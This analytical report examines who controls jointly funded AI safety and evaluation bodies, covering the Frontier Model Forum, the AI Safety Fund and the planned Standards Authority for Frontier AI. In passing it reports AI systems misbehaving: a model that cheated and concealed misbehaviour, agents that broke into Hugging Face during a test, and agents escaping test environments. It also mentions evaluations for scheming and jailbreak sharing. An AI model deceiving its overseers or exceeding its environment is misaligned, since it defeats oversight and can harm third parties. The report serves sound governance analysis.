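# Whether and when AI developers should cede control of jointly funded safety and evaluation bodies

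## What it means to control a joint safety body

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for customers and staff, but several of them also jointly fund organisations that do safety research, set standards or evaluate models. This report calls these organisations joint bodies. A stronger joint body may start by early 2027. OpenAI confirmed in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that the work had begun, and *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a press report that it would have no government oversight. People disagree about whether developers should keep control of joint bodies, and "control" covers several separate powers.

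Suppose three rivals pay equal shares for a body that tests their models before release. Its staff find a serious fault in one company's new model and are about to publish a finding that would delay the launch by months. The board can stop them if enough directors vote to do so. The company might also stop them by asking the body's chief executive to wait for more tests, cutting off the staff's access to the model, refusing consent under a confidentiality agreement, or announcing that it is leaving.

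US tax officials have had to define control because donors sometimes set up charities and go on running them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), substantial donors and certain other insiders control a charity if their combined votes or positions let them force it to take any step that significantly affects its operation, or prevent it from taking one. Half the votes or a veto is normally enough. The rule covers only "supporting organizations", charities that exist to support other charities, and a joint AI body need not be one. The test is still useful because it counts the power to block decisions as control, even without the power to force them.

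### Eight powers

Control of a joint safety body consists of eight powers: appointing and removing directors, hiring the chief executive, setting the budget, choosing what to examine, granting access to models, approving publication, amending the charter, and leaving or dissolving the body.

Appointment is the broadest of these, and it rarely requires anyone to give an order, because a director who wants another term knows who will decide on it. Under the tax rules in MSSU's *Federal Regulations*, a university reprint, organisations that appoint or elect most of a charity's board stand to it roughly as a parent company stands to a subsidiary, even if none of the people they choose represents them. In one example, a research council has seven sponsors, and each elects three of its 30 trustees. Together they elect 21, so they direct the council. Independent directors, meaning board members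 with no employment by, contract with or financial stake in a funder, can still owe their seats to the funders.

The chief executive decides who leads a test, when a draft is ready, and how the summary describes a borderline result. These decisions never reach a board that meets four times a year. The executive also decides how much to rely on secondees, people who work at the body while a funder still employs them and who will probably return to that funder.

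A funder that controls the budget can respond to an unwelcome finding a year later by shrinking the team that produced it. Earmarking is less visible. The tax regulation even includes, as an example of control, a large donor's right to choose each year which charities receive the income from its gift.

Whoever chooses what a safety body examines can make its findings misleading even if every published statement is true. A body that tests only publicly sold models, for example, will miss hazards in models that the developer uses only internally. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should cover internal use for this reason, and that they should set their own criteria, which companies now often preselect. They report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

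A developer controls access by default, because the model runs on its own computers. Evaluators who can only send questions to the finished product will see how it behaves with its safeguards on. To find out how dangerous it could be if those safeguards failed, they need a version without them. To check a company's claims about its conduct, they need incident reports, decision logs and interviews with staff. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by the advocacy group Fathom, makes the point that the degree of access shapes an evaluator's whole method. A company can also delay full access until a few days before launch. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

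A recent example of a developer's power to approve publication comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR is an outside evaluator, not a joint body, but a joint body might sign a similar contract. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report on testing GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sides understood informally that the review was for confidential material. METR changed none of its conclusions, and it could freely publish whatever rested on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

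Earlier, when readers asked what had been cut from METR's report on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed details of a checklist, longer extracts of the model's reasoning and context about an interim report. He too said that the cuts had not affected the conclusions or the tone. These are METR's own accounts, and they describe fairly easy cases. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, so the main conclusion gave the company little reason to use its right. OpenAI did allow the observation that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. Nobody outside the companies has yet seen how the same clause would work on a finding that delayed a launch.

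Whoever can amend the charter can take back any of the other powers. Founders often keep this as a reserved power, meaning the founding documents leave the decision to the funders even when they hold a minority on the board. The last power, to leave or dissolve the body, is discussed further below.

### Funding, independence and accountability

A funder can pay for a body without controlling it, just as a litigant who pays a court fee does not choose the judge. Payment gives a funder leverage when the funder can change it in response to the body's findings. A levy keeps the body funded but removes most of this leverage, because a formula sets the payment and a funder cannot reduce or withhold it over a finding. Funders cede control when they transfer the eight powers to people they can neither appoint nor remove, even if they still pay the entire bill.

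Several proposals try to separate funding from control. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pool their money in a common assessment fund, so that no evaluator depends on direct payment from the company it is testing. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* adds that companies should hold no board seats and that no evaluator should depend on a single funder. Pooling the money does not settle who runs the fund. If the contributing companies choose its managers, they still have indirect influence over the evaluators.

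A developer can also have control over a safety body without funding it. For example, it has a good deal of control if it decides whether the testers may see its model.

Here, a body is independent if it is free from its funders' control, and accountable if it has to answer to someone. It can be one without the other. A testing institute with a large endowment and a board that elects its own successors would be independent of developers, but nobody outside it could correct it if its methods were poor or its directors took a dislike to one company. A trade association is accountable but not independent, because it answers regularly to its members, the companies it would be testing.

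Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be both independent and accountable. Auditors would be free of commercial and political influence, but an "auditor of auditors" could withdraw their accreditation. Companies under audit would get a structured chance to correct factual errors, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions. A body can therefore be held accountable for its methods, spending and mistakes without anyone having the power to approve its findings in advance. Deciding who should judge its methods is harder, because most people competent to do so work or have worked for frontier developers, or hold shares in them.

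### The legal forms

Three of the terms that come up in this debate are from US law, and people often read more into them than they contain.

A 501(c)(6) organisation, named after a section of the tax code, is a business league or trade association that advances the common interests of an industry. Its members usually pay dues. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity in the broad sense, and its purposes must be charitable, scientific, educational or similar. A (c)(6) organisation can also run a separate (c)(3), as in an example in the Code of Federal Regulations where a medical association runs a fund for medical education.

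"Public charity" is a narrower label, since every 501(c)(3) organisation is either a public charity or a private foundation, according to the Treasury text in Tax Notes' *IRS Publishes Final, Temporary Regs on Payout Requirements*. One common way to qualify is to draw at least a third of total support from the public, although older training material from the IRS, the US tax authority, describes a 10 per cent fallback for organisations that meet further conditions. A body funded only by three companies would probably struggle to meet either threshold. Charitable status restricts what an organisation may do with its money far more than it restricts who sits on the board.

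Control of a nonprofit depends largely on whether it has voting members. Members typically elect the directors and vote on changes to the charter and on dissolution. If the three funders are the only voting members, they can replace the board even if every director is independent. If there are no voting members, the directors usually choose their own successors, and the founders' influence fades unless they have reserved powers for themselves in the charter. In a 2024 guide on supporting organizations, the IRS tells its examiners to check for veto rights as well as vote shares, and for indirect ties such as a job with a donor.

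A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry. The term describes a function, so such a body can also be a nonprofit corporation. In US finance, these organisations work under a government agency's supervision. AI executives most often cite FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes as a private, industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. Another industry that copies the model can easily leave out that supervision.

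### A nine-seat board

Suppose the imaginary testing body has a board of five independent directors and four from industry. It could truthfully say in a press release that independents hold the majority. But if its charter requires two thirds of the board, or six directors, to approve any finding adverse to a funder, the four industry directors can block publication even when all five independents vote for it.

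If a decision needs k votes out of n seats, then n − k + 1 directors can block it. Here that is 9 − 6 + 1 = 4, which is the number of industry seats. If one of those seats went to a sixth independent director, the industry directors could no longer block a decision by themselves.

Making the director from the affected company step aside would not stop the other three industry directors from blocking a motion on this board. If the charter requires two thirds of the votes cast, a motion would need six votes from the remaining eight directors, since two thirds of eight is 5.33, and only five of them are independent. The independents could pass it on their own only if two of the four industry directors stayed out, since two thirds of seven is 4.67.

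A simple majority would let the five independents publish on their own, but if one of them abstained, the vote would tie at four to four. The default matters as much as the threshold. If findings go out automatically unless six directors vote to withhold them, the same two-thirds rule protects publication, because the four industry directors would need two independents to vote with them.

The two-thirds rule gives the industry directors a joint veto, which may amount to control under the tax regulation even though they hold only four of the nine seats. Their 44 per cent share is below the regulation's halfway threshold, and the regulation's own example of a board that donors do not control by their numbers alone has two insiders among five trustees. But that example assumes that no trustee has a veto. It is an open question whether a tax official would treat a single publication as a step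 that significantly affects the organisation, though it is hard to think of a step more likely to qualify when the body exists to publish test results.

### The right to leave

Suppose the founders fix all of this. Independents hold every seat, a simple majority decides, and no funder reviews the text. Each of the three developers pays $10 million a year and may withdraw on ninety days' notice.

The company facing the delay can still tell the chief executive that it is thinking of leaving. If it leaves, the body loses a third of its income and its access to the model in question. The other two developers would then be paying for tests and accepting delays that their rival had escaped, so each would have a reason to leave too. The directors can foresee all of this before they vote, so the threat can affect their decision even if nobody makes it aloud, and that effect won't appear in the voting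 record.

Brundage and colleagues describe the same pressure on auditors. They argue that payment should not depend on the result, but that this is not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on a favourable finding. They note that in other fields, the usual warning sign is one client supplying 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. A joint body with three equal funders would get 33 per cent of its funding from each. It would need seven equal funders to bring each share below 15 per cent, and eleven to bring it below 10. There may not be eleven frontier developers, and Brundage and colleagues concede that the threshold for AI might have to be higher.

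Long notice periods and levies help secure a joint body's funding, but they do less to secure its access to models, which a company can withdraw in an afternoon. The law can protect that access in a way that a charter cannot. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body to which developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them would become a condition of deployment in the US market, according to TechCentral. A developer could threaten to leave during the voluntary phase, but after that, leaving would mean giving up American customers. A backstop, meaning a public authority able to act if the joint body fails or companies ignore it, can similarly weaken the threat.

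### Who could receive control

The funders could hand their powers to independent trustees who have no ties to the companies, choose their own successors and are bound mainly by the purposes in the founding documents. They could also hand them to a government agency, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for a federal one modeled on the aviation regulator, with statutory power to block unsafe models. A mixed membership would spread the powers among groups with different interests. Hassabis's plan has such a board, with a majority of independent technical experts and seats for industry, government and open-source developers. Or a legislature could write the body's powers, appointments and perhaps its income into law while leaving the work in private hands. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose comes close to this, since it would be a nonprofit whose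 standards need final approval from the government.

One institution need not hold all eight powers. An agency could approve appointments to a board of trustees, the board alone could decide what to publish, and a statute could set the levy. The developers would still control access to the models until a contract or a law required them to grant it.

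## The Frontier Model Forum and the AI Safety Fund

Frontier developers already run one joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 to identify good safety practice, support research and share information about risks between companies. Amazon and Meta joined later. Chris Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, counted the same six members in his June 2026 testimony to Congress. TechCentral described Elon Musk's xAI as the only major frontier lab outside the Forum.

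The Forum is a small 501(c)(6) organisation funded by its members' fees. In its first year, July 2023 to June 2024, it took in $2 million in dues and spent just over $1 million, a fifth of it on legal fees, according to its tax return, republished on the website Siviq. Meserole started in October 2023, and the first employee under him started in March 2024. The Forum reported $3 million in revenue for the following year in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Both totals fit a flat fee of $500,000 per company, from four members in the first year and six in the second, though this fee is only an inference. If it is right, each of the six companies supplies about 17 per cent of the Forum's income, slightly more than the share that auditors in other fields treat as a warning sign.

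### Who holds the eight powers

Each voting member appoints one director. All six directors listed in the 2025 annual report were executives of member companies, and at least four of them worked in policy or public affairs.

The first tax return nevertheless counted four of the five voting directors as independent. On that form, "independent" mainly means that directors are not paid by the nonprofit and have no significant business dealings with it, so a Microsoft executive who sits on the board unpaid can easily qualify. The fifth director was apparently Meserole, who drew a salary. Anyone who used tax filings to compare the independence of joint bodies would therefore be badly misled about this one.

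No single company controls the Forum. If its board decides by simple majority, four of the six directors can pass a motion and three can block one. Five companies could therefore outvote a sixth whose conduct worried them, but each would know the others might judge its own model next. A director who voted to criticise a rival would also have to explain the vote to an employer that wanted the rival's cooperation on other matters.

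To bring in outside views, the founders promised in their founding announcement, *Our purpose*, an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" to help guide strategy. In October, Reuters (2023) reported that the Forum would set up the board in the coming months. In September 2024 the Forum was still promising, on its *Our mission* page, a global advisory board with members from academia and civil society. By September 2026 it had removed that sentence from the page, and its 2025 annual report does not mention an advisory board. The promised board would only have given advice and would have held none of the eight powers.

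The directors oversee Meserole and presumably approve his budget and choice of topics, since nobody else could. In its first tax return, the Forum reported that no governance decisions were reserved for its members or needed approval from anyone outside the board. The member companies hardly needed such powers, because they appointed the directors themselves. The Forum also reported that it had a conflict-of-interest policy but no whistleblower policy and no independent audit of its accounts. Those gaps are easier to excuse in an organisation's first year than they would be now.

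The Forum does not explain on its governance page who approves a report before publication. Its staff convene working groups with experts from the member companies and from outside, and several of the resulting papers set out what the companies agree on. A paper that claims to describe a consensus among six companies is unlikely to include a standard that one of them rejects, so each company probably has some influence over the text even without a formal veto.

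Member companies control access to their models, and membership gives the Forum no right to inspect their systems. The Forum mainly convenes meetings, writes and makes grants. Members can also leave. As of June 2025, they had to commit to at least three years of financial support, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. If that term applied to the four founders from the start, it ended in the summer of 2026. The Forum had little in reserve at the end of its first year, with assets of about $1 million, half of which it had yet to receive.

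### Which of its functions need outsiders' trust

In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about risks. The Forum said in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that the sharing is voluntary and that it had spent the previous year working out the scope with the companies' experts and lawyers. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards), and threats, such as attackers' attempts to gain access to a model. It also covers "capabilities of concern", which include helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks and acting autonomously.

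Members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. Outsiders cannot check how much they shared or how quickly, but that may not matter much for this function, because the information's users are the other companies' security teams, who can test a jailbreak themselves. The main requirement is that the companies trust one another.

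The arrangement also serves the members' commercial interests. A blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese rivals who were copying their models' abilities. This account is second-hand, but companies with a common problem would naturally use a private channel this way.

*FMF Information Sharing* describes a mechanism that was originally meant to connect industry, civil society and government. So far, the Forum's agreement is only between the six companies.

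Outsiders' trust matters more for the Forum's technical reports, which cover how to assess dangerous capabilities, where to set risk thresholds, which safeguards to use and how third parties should assess a developer. One paper from May 2025 describes an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological abilities should lead to further assessment or stronger safeguards. Readers need more trust to accept the threshold as the right one than to accept the paper as an account of what six companies think, because a stricter threshold would cause those companies delays and lost sales. The paper on third-party assessment raises a similar difficulty, since the companies are helping to define good practice for the people who examine them.

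Another paper, from March 2025, sorts the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: those to publish, those to share only with trusted experts, and those to keep private. Keeping some results private makes sense, because a detailed account of what a model can do with a pathogen could help someone misuse the model. But the paper reflects the preliminary thinking of the member companies, which also have a commercial interest in what outsiders see.

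Outsiders' trust matters most for grants that fund independent research. If people suspect that a developer steered money away from awkward questions, they will discount a reassuring result even when the researchers did honest work. The companies recognised this in 2023 and had another organisation administer the grants.

### How the AI Safety Fund came under the Forum

The Forum announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million in commitments. These came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum now lists Schmidt Sciences in place of Schmidt himself, and it gives the fund's size as $12 million in its 2025 annual report.

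The fund's first administrator was the Meridian Institute, a US nonprofit consultancy that had worked since 1997 on issues such as climate, food systems and public health. The companies did not control Meridian, but it had ties to them. In *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), Meridian said that it would draw on the member companies' expertise, that the fund would have an advisory board, and that future announcements would come from the Forum.

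The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes them as "solicited grantees", so the fund approached them rather than holding an open competition. One resulting project was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research.

Meridian ran an open call for the second round. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), which requested cybersecurity proposals, stated that the fund was independent of its funders and that applicants critical of those funders could still receive awards. It offered grants of $350,000 to $600,000 for projects lasting up to a year, under a conflict-of-interest policy.

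Even under outside administration, both rounds required projects to study deployed versions of frontier models, which excluded any model that a developer was using only internally. The reason may be innocent, since outside researchers rarely have access to undeployed models.

On 12 May 2025 the fund's administrator, the Meridian Institute (2025), announced that it was closing because of a financial crisis, which it blamed on a shrinking pipeline of work and the poor funding climate for US nonprofits. (The Forum dates the announcement to June.) In a website notice that survives in a mirror copy, the AI Safety Fund told applicants that the Forum would take over its management. It presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage, saying it would help align research spending with emerging safety priorities.

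Applications for the second round had closed in January 2025, while Meridian was still in charge. The Forum made the awards in November and named the recipients in December, in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It gave more than $5.2 million to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals by what it called a "rigorous review process". The Forum did not say who reviewed the proposals, or how much of the review Meridian had finished before closing.

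Control of the fund moved towards its corporate funders. The people who ran it used to answer to Meridian's board, and they now answer to the Forum's board, on which each of the four corporate funders has a seat. The philanthropic funders, Tallinn and the foundations, appoint nobody to that board. Amazon and Meta each appoint a director, although the Forum does not list them among the fund's supporters. On an earlier version of its *AI Safety Fund* page, the Forum described the fund as "administered independently". On the August 2026 version, it says that it manages the fund directly.

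Nothing in the public record suggests that the companies sought this. Meridian ran out of money, and someone had to administer the grants. Meridian was considering other organisations as homes for some of its projects, but neither it nor the Forum said publicly whether anyone had approached another administrator for the fund. The fund's independence had depended on the finances of a single contractor, apparently with no outside successor arranged, so the funders' own association was the convenient choice when that contractor failed.

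It is harder to tell whether the change has affected the research. The second-round recipients include Apollo Research, for work on detecting AI agents that scheme against their users, and FAR.AI, SecureBio and several universities. They do not look as if they were chosen to flatter developers, but they are weak evidence of how the Forum would choose on its own, because Meridian had set the terms of that competition.

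How the Forum spends the remaining money will be a better test. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, which would leave at most $2.8 million of the $12 million before administrative costs. The Forum plans to spend it on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". In 2024 the fund had planned open calls across three broad areas and invited researchers to comment on its agenda. A narrower focus makes sense when there is less to spend, but it gives more influence to whoever decides what counts as a bottleneck. That is now the Forum, which is run by the companies whose models the grantees study.

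### Whether members can judge one another

Critics of industry bodies doubt that companies can hold each other to account. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned in TechCentral that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems" and gives governments cover to look active. He was speaking about AI governance in general, but the description fits the Forum's membership. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article by 李 relaying The Information, cites another sceptic, who has worked on Forum matters, as saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

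To join the Forum, a company must show that it has a record of safety work and a review process that could delay or suspend a model's deployment, so membership implies a degree of approval. But the published criteria include no procedure for rechecking members or expelling those that no longer qualify. If a member fell short, its own appointee would be on the board that had to deal with it.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-source AI models, during a safety test. The sharing agreement covers information about cyberattack capabilities and model autonomy, so OpenAI could have used it to warn the other five companies. But sharing is voluntary, so the decision would have been OpenAI's, and the public would have had no way of knowing what it shared.

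Defenders reply that companies will share sensitive information only inside a closed group. Nuclear operators likewise keep their peer reviews confidential. One contributor to an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, suggests that a company's lawyers and communications staff would more readily approve sending safety research to other labs than publishing it, because the risk of bad publicity is lower. The writer also points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how anyone would enforce it.

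This is a good argument for a private channel between security teams, but a much weaker one for a board made up entirely of the companies' own staff. Independent directors can sign confidentiality agreements, and most board decisions, such as how to divide a grant budget, don't require anyone to see a working jailbreak. When they hired Meridian, the companies accepted that grant-making does not need a closed membership. The Forum could keep its information-sharing network under the members' control and still give outsiders control of the fund.

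In September 2026, the Forum's public description of its governance included no plan to cede control or add independent directors. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might test models itself, but 李 reports no agreed division of work between it and the Forum.

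## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are planning another, more ambitious joint body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would set standards for testing and auditing frontier models, and it might test the models itself. In early December 2026 it was still a plan, and most of what is publicly known about its design comes from a single news report with unnamed sources. The proposal that inspired it is better documented. Demis Hassabis published it under his own name in July.

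### Hassabis's proposal

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, suggested that the United States set up a standards body modelled on a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation such as FINRA. The federal government would oversee it in either form. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

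Industry would provide most of the authority's funding. Hassabis expected this to be a substantial sum, because the authority would have to attract leading researchers and pay for the computing power to run large-scale tests. He did not propose a levy or say how the companies would divide the cost, so a company might be able to cut its payment after a bad test result.

He wrote that the board would include leading independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The essay does not promise the independent experts a majority, as some accounts of the plan do. Its wording would allow a board of nine company executives, two professors and two open-source developers. It also does not specify the number of seats or who would appoint the members.

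The authority would decide which models count as "Frontier-class" by setting thresholds on a series of benchmarks, and would update these as models improved. The rules could cover any model above the thresholds, from any country, whether or not its developer had released it openly. Models below the thresholds, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The authority would test models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that AI agents deceive people or try to get around their safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Labs would help with tests that bear on national security.

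Hassabis's first stage, voluntary review up to 30 days before release, resembles what the government had already asked for. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to selected partners (The National Law Review, *The Trump AI Executive Order*, 2026). CBS News later reported that the framework was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. Hassabis would give a similar decision to a body funded mainly by industry.

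### A trigger for compulsory testing

The second stage would start once the assessment protocol is "shown to be effective and robust", in Hassabis's words. This resembles a handover trigger, meaning a date, condition or event that starts a transfer of control, but it would only make the tests compulsory for models deployed in the US market. The same people could go on appointing the directors, setting the budget and approving the reports. Every frontier developer would then have to pass the test, including newcomers with no say in it, so if the founding companies still controlled the board, they would also control access to the US market.

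Hassabis does not say who would judge whether the protocol had met the condition. The body's own staff would understand the tests best, but they would be judging their own work, and a favorable judgment would give their employer legal power. A company that expected to pass easily might want compulsory testing soon, especially if it would slow down a rival, while one with a model that might fail could keep asking for more evidence. The government is the obvious judge, since only the law can close a market, but it would need people who could assess the protocol without relying on the companies' experts.

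The judge would also have to decide how much evidence is enough. Researchers could test a protocol on models they had deliberately made dangerous and count how many it missed. If it caught all ten out of ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. It would have to catch 59 in a row to bring that figure below 5 per cent, and this assumes that the planted dangers resemble real ones. Hassabis also wants the body to update its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first, so strong evidence about the spring version might not apply to the autumn one. The judge would probably have to approve the body's method for making tests rather than any particular set of tests.

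The essay proposes one shift of power away from the companies. The body would at first develop its tests in consultation with them, but "eventually" it should be able to write held-out tests, which developers have not seen and so cannot train their models to pass. This would reduce the companies' influence over what the body examines. However, the essay sets no date or condition for the change, and it would achieve little if the companies could still replace the people who write the tests.

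Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier companies if the situation became serious enough, but he does not say who would decide when it was. That decision would cost the funders more than any other, so a board they controlled would find it especially hard to make.

### How the plan lost its federal overseer

The Trump administration was working on a similar idea. The week Hassabis published his essay, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator. The regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives FINRA its authority.

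AI companies had reasons to want a standing regulator. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI had significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. Banks, which feared AI-assisted cyberattacks, would also have had more say in setting the standards. But Eastland and Cook could not establish how the government would fund the regulator, what tests it would use, or what role a securities agency would play in overseeing companies that had not yet gone public.

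The administration then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for the companies that build the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Progress on the order had reportedly stopped by 28 August, when Hess (2026) described the draft in *US still pinning down AI approach*.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk seem to have been largely responsible for stalling the plan for an industry-funded regulator. According to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, they did so by telling President Trump about their concerns. Musk's part is surprising, because he had praised Hassabis's proposal in July. 李 mentions only Zuckerberg and Huang, while Stan relayed that the draft had failed to win enough support inside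 the administration. These accounts are compatible, since Trump's advisers were already divided. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, often pushed for more scrutiny of AI models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, had persuaded him in May to drop an order that would have put models through an extended government review, and the June order was a slimmed-down replacement.

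李 reports that after the draft stalled, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything further. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* says the three were already talking by early September. Later that month, they were reportedly going ahead without government oversight.

The companies first looked for a federal partner and the government declined, which counts against the suspicion that they invented SAFA to escape a regulator. But the lack of supervision will have the same effects whoever is to blame. Although SAFA's organisers still cite FINRA as their model, no agency could reject its rules or step in if SAFA ignored a danger.

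### Meta's and Nvidia's objections

Zuckerberg opposes a common body whether or not the government supervises it. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he thinks each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. He argues that AI developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, according to a summary in the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

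AI agents escaped from test environments at several companies even though those companies already risked losing customers and facing lawsuits if their products caused harm. Fladgate lists Meta among the four companies that confirmed such failures in September. The incidents make it harder to argue that each company's own caution is enough, though they do not prove that a joint body would have prevented them.

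In September, Huang said that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science" and that making them was irresponsible, The Straits Times reported. If he is right, there is much less reason to build a joint body. His company sells chips to AI developers, so a coordinated slowdown would probably reduce its sales.

The organisers have commercial interests too. Their body would write the benchmarks that determine which of their competitors need testing, and the head of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the leading US labs of forming a cartel. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. According to Fladgate, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, because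 they might be protecting their own market position.

Three competitors that jointly delayed one another's products would take a legal risk unless they had a waiver or a government supervisor. Their lawyers may therefore prefer a body that publishes standards to one that can delay a launch. The slowdown Hassabis had in mind would be the hardest function to keep.

### What the three companies reportedly plan

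On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Many other outlets repeated the story but added little independent confirmation, and Stan said her publication had not verified it. OpenAI's statement of 15 September confirmed only that the company was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea from Hassabis's proposal.

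SAFA would reportedly turn developers' existing voluntary safety promises into specific standards of practice. It would also support third-party testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and set qualifications for independent auditors, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

Starting from existing promises should make agreement easier, but the standards could be slow to cover a danger that no company has yet made a promise about. SAFA would also have the power to qualify auditors, so if the companies controlled it, they would indirectly influence who may examine them, even when SAFA itself examined nobody. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would do similar work, but the government would approve its standards.

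The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models in-house. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Industry insiders doubt that CAISI has enough money or technical expertise to keep up with increasingly complex models, ETV Bharat reports. Some members of the group want to add to CAISI's tests, but they have not settled how the two organisations would divide the work, according to 李.

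Whether SAFA runs its own tests or only writes standards would affect how much the companies could influence it. A small staff can write standards without access to unreleased models. Testing requires costly computing power and early access to each model, both of which the developers would supply. In-house testing would give SAFA's staff first-hand evidence, but it would also give the companies more ways to put pressure on them.

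The companies have approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming SAFA's chief executive, according to 金融界. He was a partner at the venture capital firm a16z before he advised the White House on AI policy from January 2025 to June 2026. ETV Bharat reports that the companies also approached Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. 李 reports that the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg are also under discussion for the senior posts. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not contacted all the candidates, and some may no longer be under consideration.

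Krishnan and Prabhakar served presidents of different parties, which might help SAFA win political support. Their standing would protect them somewhat, since a company would be embarrassed to dismiss a well-known chief executive over a safety finding, but SAFA would still need a rule about who can dismiss them. Christiano's seat at the OpenAI Foundation would be an obvious objection to making him an independent director, although the reports connect him only with an advisory role.

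Membership is also unsettled. 李 reports that the organisers do not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many open-source developers, but that SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models reached the threshold. Some in the industry fear that this would create a barrier to entry and give open-source developers little say in writing the standards. Hassabis had offered those developers representation on the board, but nobody has reported whether SAFA would keep that offer.

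The reports do not cover how directors would be chosen, how the companies would share the cost, or whether a company could withdraw its money. Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers are also unknown. A private body can refuse a certificate, publish a failure or expel a member only if its charter allows it, and a company that never joined could ignore refusals and expulsions. SAFA could not keep a model off the US market unless the government acted on its findings.

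### Status in December 2026

No company announcement or established news report of a launch had surfaced by early December. One aggregator claimed that SAFA had formally launched in early October, but stronger sources described only a plan, and the claimed date was within about two weeks of the report that the working group was still looking for a chief executive. The companies' reported launch window runs into early 2027, so the absence of a launch does not yet mean that they are late or have given up.

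### The White House Accord

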